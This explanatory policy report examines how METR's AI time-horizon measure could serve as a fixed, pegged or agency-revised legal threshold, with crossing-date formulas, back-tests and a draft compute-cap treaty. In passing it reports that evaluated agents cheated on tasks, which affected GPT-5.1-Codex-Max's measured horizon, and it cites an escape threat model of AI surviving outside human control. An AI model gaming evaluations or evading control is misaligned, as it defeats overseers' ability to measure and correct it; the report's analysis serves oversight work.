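# Fixed, indexed and agency-updated legal thresholds for AI task-completion time horizons

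## What a time horizon measures and what a legal threshold does

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. They found that the highest measured horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

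A legal threshold is a number that decides when a rule applies. Such numbers always look a little arbitrary, and LawAI, a legal research institute, compares them to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66. Lawmakers already use thresholds for advanced AI, mostly based on the amount of computation used to train a model. If they used task length in hours instead, they would have to decide what happens to the number as AI systems improve. They could fix it in the statute, peg it to the most capable models, or let an agency revise it.

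The policy aim behind considering hours is to keep AI a tool that does a bounded piece of work and hands it back for a person to check. The longer the task a system can finish unsupervised, the more it does between human checks. A person can check every small bug fix an AI makes, but an AI that delivers a month's software project makes hundreds of decisions that nobody reviews at the time. Human working time also puts very different jobs on one scale, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls a "common currency". The Center for AI Policy's *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* recommends the measure to policymakers as an intuitive way to compare AI autonomy with human abilities, and METR cited it in its comment on the US government's AI Action Plan. Task length is still only a proxy, since it doesn't determine how much harm a task can do.

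### Hours in existing laws and policies

No law, bill or better-known proposal appears to set a threshold in task hours yet. US bills on advanced AI generally set thresholds by training compute. The hours that do appear in these bills are deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The nearest precedents come from companies and researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once wrote a range of hours into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about when it will add safety measures. Anthropic would consider a model safely short of automating AI research if it could not do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own. This threshold had no legal force, and Anthropic could rewrite it at will. By July 2026 the *Responsible Scaling Policy*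 (2026) had reached version 3.4.

METR used a higher figure, a 50% horizon of 20 hours, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It projected that OpenAI's models would stay below that level for the next six months, and judged the level too low for an AI to speed up AI research tenfold, or to survive and defend itself outside human control. Kwa and colleagues identified a still higher level, one working month (167 hours), at which they could not rule out catastrophic harm.

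The numbers available to a legislator therefore differ by a factor of more than eighty, partly because they were chosen for different purposes. Anthropic chose a low number because it wanted an early warning, whereas METR's 20 hours was a level it still thought safe.

### How METR calculates the horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, doing the tasks, and used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives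 one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks they had no human times, so they used estimates.

They then gave the same tasks to AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

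The third step is to fit a curve. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If t is the length of a task, the probability p that the agent succeeds is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit finds the two values, h and β, that best match the agent's record, with some down-weighting of tasks that closely resemble each other. The value h is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so it is the 50% time horizon. The value β sets how steeply success falls away as tasks lengthen. The horizon at any other success rate follows by rearranging the formula, as METR (2026) sets out:

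horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, the bracket equals one quarter. A hypothetical Model A with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A hypothetical Model B with the same h but a shallower curve (β = 0.7) has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is about 33 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
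|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 27% |

A threshold of 45 minutes at 80% success would cover Model A but not Model B, although B does better on the longest tasks. A statute that gave a number of hours without a success rate would be unusable. Among real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Legislators might well prefer a much higher rate, since succeeding half the time is a poor standard for reliable work. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

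A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then recalculated it as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is a strictly better set of results. The fitted curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under a ten-hour threshold at 50%, the better results would have moved the model from above the threshold to below it.

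The error bars are also wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes this to a test suite that the best models have nearly exhausted. It has few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

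The growth trend is more certain than any single model's measured horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for a legal threshold, which depends on the measured horizon of one particular model.

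### What the hours do and do not describe

A time horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the AI runs. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. A law that forbade AI systems to run unattended for more than eight hours would therefore restrict something different from a law based on an eight-hour time horizon.

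Running time is a poor guide to ability because a long run may simply be a sign of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Its main example is an agent that took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the system, and one of them was a message to the wrong person.

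Several short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

An AI's time horizon also depends on which people are timed on the tasks. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, and METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. In a small test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the people who maintained the code. The same AI would have a much shorter horizon if METR used the maintainers' times instead.

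A time horizon also depends on the kind of work measured. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and the agents it tested did worse on "messier" tasks without clear instructions or feedback. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR-style estimates are far longer than horizons in practice. In Naam's comparison, the estimates at 80% success were 33 and 41 times longer than figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. These ratios are rough, because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a separate index of model capability, but the direction fits METR's caveats.

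The same proportional increase in a time horizon can be a small or a large step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

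### The parts of a legal threshold

A workable legal threshold needs a number, a metric, a method of measurement, a covered party, a legal consequence and a rule for change. The compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, shows how these parts fit together. The table compares it with a hypothetical rule based on hours. The details of the order come from the overview *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

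| Part | Executive Order 14110 | An invented rule in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Computing operations used in training | 50% time horizon |
| Number | More than 10^26 | More than 40 hours |
| Measurement method | A count, which developers can estimate before training | A named set of tasks, with rules for running and scoring them |
| Covered party | Companies developing such a model or intending to | The model's developer |
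| Legal consequence | Reporting to the government | Notifying a regulator before release |
| Rule for change | The Commerce Department defines and updates the technical conditions | Fixed, pegged or agency-revised |

Time horizons differ most from compute in how they are measured. Before starting a training run, a developer can work out roughly how much compute it will use, but would have to forecast the model's time horizon, which can't be measured until the model exists. An evaluation then typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, including human review of runs in which the agent may have cheated.

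Measurement choices can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes. Counting the runs in which it cheated as successes would have raised the estimate to three hours and 50 minutes, and preliminary results suggested that running it in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold would have lowered it to less than one hour. Under a three-hour threshold, the treatment of cheating would have determined whether the law covered the model.

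Lawmakers also disagree about who should carry the duties. CSIS notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers, while SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also covered compute providers and auditors. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes applying frontier AI laws to large developers as companies instead of to individual models. A time horizon describes a model, so a rule of that kind would have to link the model to the company, for example by covering any developer whose best model exceeds the threshold.

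### Caps and triggers

A trigger is a threshold above which duties such as testing, reporting or notification begin. The executive order's 10^26 threshold was a trigger because a company could train a model above it but had to report to the government.

A cap is a threshold above which a developer may not build or release a system. The campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 operations, which would be a cap for developers without one. A time-horizon cap might forbid releasing any model with a 50% horizon above 40 hours.

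Measurement error does more harm under a cap than under a trigger. A developer whose model is wrongly measured as over the threshold files unnecessary reports under a trigger but loses the product under a cap. An error in the other direction under a cap allows the release of a system that the legislature meant to ban. If the cap applies to building a model rather than releasing it, the developer must also forecast the model's time horizon before training begins.

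### Three ways of writing the number

A fixed threshold is a number in the statute that only the legislature can change. A 40-hour threshold stays at 40 hours however capable AI systems become.

A pegged threshold is a fraction of the time horizon of frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. If the law set it at half the longest measured horizon, the threshold would rise from six hours to 12 as that horizon rose from 12 hours to 24. The law would also have to specify whether frontier models include those that companies have built but not released.

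An agency-revised threshold is one that an executive agency may change under powers the legislature has given it. The legislature usually sets a starting number and may limit how the agency can change it.

One law can combine these designs. The final version of SB 1047 applied to models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a training cost of $100 million. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have replaced the compute threshold, but changing the cost threshold would have required a new statute.

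## When a fixed number of hours would be crossed

When a statute sets a threshold in hours, the legislature can use today's longest time horizon and its doubling time to estimate when AI systems will first exceed that threshold. The estimated date shows how long the legislature has before the duty or ban starts to apply, though crossing the threshold does not necessarily mean the law has failed.

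### The crossing formula

Let H0 be the longest measured horizon today and D the doubling time in months. If growth stays steady, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

The frontier crosses a threshold T when H(t) equals T. Solving for t gives:

t = D × log2(T / H0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's horizon and the threshold. If the horizon today is five hours, a 40-hour threshold is three doublings away. Models would cross it in 12 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and in 21 months if it doubles every seven.

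Raising the threshold delays the crossing only a little, because each doubling of the threshold adds just one doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 15 times in five years, so a threshold that would take five years to cross must be 32,768 times today's horizon. From a horizon of one hour, that threshold would be 32,768 hours, or about 16 working years.

The formula multiplies D by the number of doublings, so an error in D moves the date more when the threshold is further away. An error in H0 moves the date by the same number of months for every threshold. The date for a distant threshold therefore depends mostly on the doubling time, and the date for a nearby one mostly on how accurately METR has measured today's best model.

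### Measured doubling times

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported a doubling time of about seven months, using models released since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Most later estimates also suggested faster growth. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

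In January 2026 METR revised its task set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and recalculated the trend. The table gives the results in days, along with the figure from METR's next major update in November 2026.

| Models and tasks used | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 162 to 223 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
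| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | – |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | – |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days (3.6 months) | – |

On the revised tasks, measuring the trend from 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the estimated doubling time by a third. The shorter period better reflects recent progress, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual model can shift the result.

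The crossing date also depends on the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, just inside the old confidence interval. For a 167-hour threshold and a starting horizon of one hour, that revision alone makes the projected crossing more than eight months earlier, although the AI systems hadn't changed.

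METR published the November update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at seven months.

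### A back-test from February 2025

A back-test shows how useful the formula would have been to a legislature in the past. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and METR now puts its 50% horizon at 60 minutes, with a confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Suppose a legislature had considered three thresholds shortly afterwards: a working day (8 hours), a working week (40 hours) and a working month (167 hours). The table gives the predicted month of crossing for each threshold and doubling time, counting from that release.

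| Threshold | Doublings from one hour | 7 months | 131 days | 4 months | 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3.0 | November 2026 | March 2026 | February 2026 | November 2025 |
| 40 hours | 5.3 | March 2028 | January 2027 | December 2026 | June 2026 |
| 167 hours | 7.4 | June 2029 | October 2027 | August 2027 | December 2026 |

The legislature would probably have used the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025, which would have put the eight-hour crossing in November 2026. But in February 2026, nine months before that date, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. A four-month doubling time would have put the crossing in February 2026.

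Going from one hour to 12 in a year takes about 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.3 months. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is consistent with doubling times of two to five months. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its interval and Claude Opus 4.6's was at the bottom, the doubling time would be 7.6 months. Two models are too few to rule out the slow rate, so the evidence for faster growth has to come from the longer series.

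The 40-hour threshold gives a second comparison. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, the frontier reached a working week about 16 months earlier than projected at the seven-month rate, and within weeks of the date projected at the four-month rate. The average doubling time over those 21 months was just under four months. This comparison is looser because METR had changed its tasks in between and "about a work week" is a rounded figure.

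Even forecasters who knew about the faster trend underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours, and got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. To allow for recent acceleration, Cotra raised that to a median guess of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The reported horizon of a working week in November is at about that 80th percentile.

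Forecasts have missed in both directions. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, at about two hours and 17 minutes.

### How an error in the level moves the date

The starting horizon, H0, is also uncertain. If the true horizon differs from the measured one by a factor k, the crossing date moves by:

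shift = D × log2(k)

The 2.3-fold systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent rate and eight months at the older one. The table applies the same formula to other errors. The 20% correction comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which describes a curve-fitting mistake that METR has since fixed. The tenfold error is hypothetical.

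| Change in the estimated horizon | Doublings | Shift if D = 3.6 months | Shift if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's correction: down by up to 20% | 0.3 | 1 month later | 2 months later |
| Counting people's failed attempts: up 28% to 47% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 to 2 months earlier | 3 to 4 months earlier |
| Systematic error in human times: factor of 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months either way | 8 months either way |
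| Tenfold error | 3.3 | 12 months either way | 23 months either way |

The faster the horizon grows, the less an error in its estimated level shifts the predicted crossing date. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, even a tenfold error shifts the date by only a year. For a distant threshold, the doubling time affects the date more than the level does. In the back-test, changing the doubling time from seven months to four moves the 167-hour crossing by 22 months, far more than a 2.3-fold error in the level does at either rate.

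The true doubling time may be shorter than the published one if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check. The long tasks would then appear shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would underestimate the time horizons of the newest models most.

### The 16-hour ceiling

METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, the day it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its chart.

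The limit follows from how METR calculates a horizon. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks shorter and longer than that, including some that the model usually fails. When a model passes almost everything, the fitted curve reaches 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, and only a few results determine where. The revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. The longest tasks took up to 30 hours.

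Including more long tasks makes the estimate more precise. With 14 long tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and with 31 it was 2.3 times. But this improvement soon disappeared with newer models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end was more than five times the estimate.

In May 2026, METR could measure whether a model had crossed an eight-hour threshold but not a 40-hour one, because its suite contained no task that long. Any finding that a model had crossed 40 hours would have required extending the curve past the data. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 included both eight and 40 hours. A regulator would have known that the model was probably above eight hours, but could not have said with any confidence whether it was above 40.

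A frontier model can also cross a threshold before anyone publishes a measurement of it. After the May update, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The chart also covers only public models. If a law applied to building a model instead of releasing it, the threshold would be crossed earlier than the chart shows.

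Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same with 167-hour tasks would take 16,700 hours and, at that hourly rate, cost more than five million dollars. Each person would also need a full working month per task, and the horizon being measured doubles in less than four months.

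### What the longer tasks changed

The November 2026 update extended the range. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. The resulting figure of about a working week is two and a half times the old ceiling. It still depends partly on estimates of how long people would take, so its level remains uncertain.

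A 167-hour threshold is only 2.1 doublings from the new starting point of 40 hours in November 2026. The table gives the crossing dates for this threshold and for a rounder one of 200 hours.

| Doubling time | 167 hours | 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| 7 months | February 2028 | March 2028 |

These dates count from the publication of the update, so they would move earlier if the frontier reached 40 hours before then. A 2.3-fold error in the level would move the July 2027 date for 167 hours to February or November 2027. Even at the slow rate, models would reach a working month about 16 months sooner than in the back-test at the same rate, because the starting point is now much higher.

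The open-ended tasks gave much weaker results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, but judgement is much harder to check this way. Models would therefore probably cross a legal threshold earlier if it measured hours only on checkable tasks than if it also included tasks that require judgement.

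### Whether the doubling time will hold

The crossing formula assumes that D stays the same, which the existing data can't confirm. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable models to METR's measurements and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

A small change in the rate of doubling shifts the crossing date much more for a distant threshold than for a nearby one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, models starting at 40 hours with a first doubling of 3.6 months reach 167 hours in 7.0 months, compared with 7.4 at a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% longer, they need 7.8 months. Starting from February 2025, with a horizon of one hour and a first doubling of seven months, the same two assumptions put the 167-hour crossing anywhere from April 2028 to February 2031. A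 legislature that wants a threshold to last several years therefore cannot reliably predict from a trend line when models will cross it.

Some researchers expect growth to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reanalysed the data from METR's original study and concluded that a plateau was plausible. If the horizon levelled off below a threshold, models would never cross it, even though the formula would give a date. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a levelling-off curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Later measurements support METR's view so far, since they show the horizon rising from one hour to a working week with no visible slowdown.

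*METR Time Horizons*, written after the January 2026 revision, gives a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and linked the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It expected growth to fall back in 2026 or 2027, because companies can no longer increase reinforcement learning's share of spending on computation so quickly once that share is sizeable. The November update's doubling time of 3.6 months also works out to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. It could still come in 2027, just as models approach the 167-hour threshold.

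Others expect growth to speed up because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as a reason to expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If the doubling time halved from 3.6 to 1.8 months, models' time horizons would grow from 40 to 167 hours in under four months, by about March 2027. However, the 3.6-month figure may already include part of this acceleration, and Anthropic's pace may differ from that of the whole field.

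In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian question a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces, which better predicted results on unseen tasks on all 12 measures used. The calculation does not use release dates, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

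The effect on crossing dates depends on the threshold. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult. All three thresholds in the back-test are well above this range, and the curve above it is close to a straight line, so the eight-hour date barely changes. The range also affects the trend, because the estimates that moved most belong to early models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and those models help to set the doubling time.

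Thresholds of 40 and 167 hours are longer than any task in that data, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight line should continue there. If 167-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI than 40-hour tasks, models would cross both thresholds at almost the same time. If difficulty rose steeply, they would cross the 167-hour threshold later than the formula predicts.

### Horizons inside AI companies

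The largest disagreement is over whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps in Naam's comparison are each about five doublings. If a legislature wanted its threshold to describe work inside those companies, and the gap stayed constant, the threshold would be crossed about 18 months later than on METR's tasks with a 3.6-month doubling time, or about three years later with a seven-month doubling time.

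Naam argues that the gap is not constant. By Naam's reconstruction, the METR-style horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's estimate had grown far more slowly since June than the METR trend. If Naam is right, a fixed delay of 18 months is too short, because the doubling time for company work is also longer.

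OpenAI's own data allow a rough check at 50% success. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how coding agents affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

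These four percentages are just enough to fit the kind of curve METR uses, with the geometric mean of each band's endpoints (2.8 and 5.7 hours) as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

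The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest figure but faster than the old seven-month trend. If that rate continued from October 2026, the horizon for agents doing OpenAI's internal work would cross eight hours in July 2027, 40 hours in July 2028 and 167 hours in May 2029. By METR's figures, the frontier is already at 40 hours.

The 80% horizon hardly moved because the fitted curve became shallower. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points in both bands, which is a larger proportional gain on the longer tasks. At that pace, the 80% horizon would double about every year and a half and take more than seven years to reach eight hours. This result is fragile because it extends a curve from two points to task lengths far outside both bands. Still, the October value is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's figures imply for OpenAI and supports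 Naam's claim of slow growth at high reliability. A statute's choice of success rate could therefore move the crossing date by years.

Part of the gap between METR's estimates and the companies' may come from whose working time they measure. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume staff who already know the work, its tasks will look shorter than METR tasks of the same difficulty. That difference alone could account for two to four of the five doublings, and it would shift every crossing date without any change in how fast AI is improving.

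When a model would cross a fixed threshold depends on the kind of work measured, even within one company. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. The same model could therefore be well over a threshold when measured on monitoring tasks and still far below it when measured on coding tasks of that kind.

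## The case for and against a number fixed in statute

The time horizons of the most capable models passed eight hours around February 2026 and reached about a working week by November, so a statute that set either threshold would already apply to those models. Critics of fixed thresholds think a law starts to become less useful once models pass its number. Whether they are right depends on why the legislature chose that number.

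### The obsolescence argument

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, wrote that "any threshold will inevitably become obsolete". They consider updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law without it may soon stop covering the systems that lawmakers had in mind. For a fixed number of hours, the argument has four steps:

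1. The frontier passes the number.
2. Before long, most new models exceed it too.
3. The regulator cannot examine them all.
4. The law therefore fails.

The first step holds for any number a legislature is likely to pick, unless horizons level off below it. The second follows because cheaper models later reach abilities that only the leading models once had. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast this pattern for training compute. They expect the number of new models above a fixed line to grow every year, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run stays fairly stable. They estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, so the number of models above a fixed time horizon may grow even faster.

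The third step depends on the regulator's budget and on how much work each model requires. If every model needs an evaluation of one or two weeks, as at METR, a few dozen models a year could overwhelm a small office. A regulator that only files notifications could handle far more. A backlog would matter more if developers had to wait for an answer, as they would under the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The Act is one of three federal bills on frontier AI described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

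A threshold that isn't updated can produce more reports than are used, as US bank reporting shows. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, a threshold that the Treasury set by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. The number of reports has risen by about 62% since 2002, and law enforcement used only a small portion of those GAO reviewed. The Treasury could have changed the threshold without Congress, so giving an agency the power to update a threshold doesn't guarantee that it will.

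### Caps tied to a danger

The fourth step does not follow if the number marks a danger. Suppose a legislature bans the release of any model with a horizon above 167 hours, because Kwa and colleagues could not rule out catastrophic harm at that level. If a developer then built a 170-hour model, the ban would stop its release, as intended. Raising the cap to 500 hours would permit the models the legislature had meant to stop. This is true however many developers have models above the cap, although the regulator would still have to identify those models.

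A legislature's reasons for raising such a cap should concern how dangerous the models are. Arnold and Bernardo point out that regulators may become confident that models above a threshold pose few or manageable risks, in which case the law covers too much. For example, long experience with 160-hour models might show that a 167-hour cap was too cautious, but the mere fact that developers can now build a 170-hour model would not show this.

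A cap can also lose its effect if people outside the law's reach can exceed it. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain processing speed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how commercial computers soon exceeded the limit and the Clinton administration repeatedly raised it to avoid harming the American computer industry. A national cap on AI could come under similar pressure if foreign developers offered models above it.

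### Triggers for the leading models

The obsolescence argument is much stronger against a trigger meant to pick out a few leading models. A legislature might want yearly audits of the five or so most capable models and choose 40 hours because only those models reach it. After another year of tenfold growth, the frontier would be at about 400 hours, and many ordinary models would probably exceed 40, so the threshold would no longer separate the leading models from the rest.

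Even then, the law would still cover the leading models, because their time horizons would be well above 40 hours. But it would also burden everyone else and divide the regulator's attention. A legislature could reduce both problems without changing the number by letting the regulator choose which covered models to audit. Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exemptions, such as one for a model that has been in use for months without materially adding to a specific risk.

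Some triggers are tied to a danger instead. A legislature might require security tests for every model with a time horizon above 40 hours because it believes that such models can carry out serious cyberattacks. If that belief is correct and a hundred models exceed 40 hours, all hundred need testing. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but leave dangerous models untested, so a larger budget or a cheaper test is the better remedy.

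### A compute cap in a draft international agreement

The most detailed example of a cap in AI policy is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance, and the coalition could monitor and pause them. Smaller runs would need no permission.

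The ban in MIRI's draft international agreement would start at 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Developers had already passed that level when MIRI published the draft. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI would need. MIRI does not consider current frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but wants the limit set below them to leave a safety margin.

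Arms control treaties offer precedents for caps below what countries can already do. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries had already exploded far larger bombs, and the treaty was meant to hinder the development of more. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

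MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can only learn what a model can do after training it, when it might be too late. A time-horizon cap on the models developers may build has the same weakness, so it would probably need a compute limit as well.

A fixed compute cap has a different weakness, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year, and expects an agreement to take one to two years to come into effect. After two years at that rate, a training run at the 10^24 limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 used. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

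The draft lets the coalition's technical body "modify" the limits, which covers both raising and lowering them because the text doesn't specify a direction. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's head can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could end an emergency reduction and restore the higher limit.

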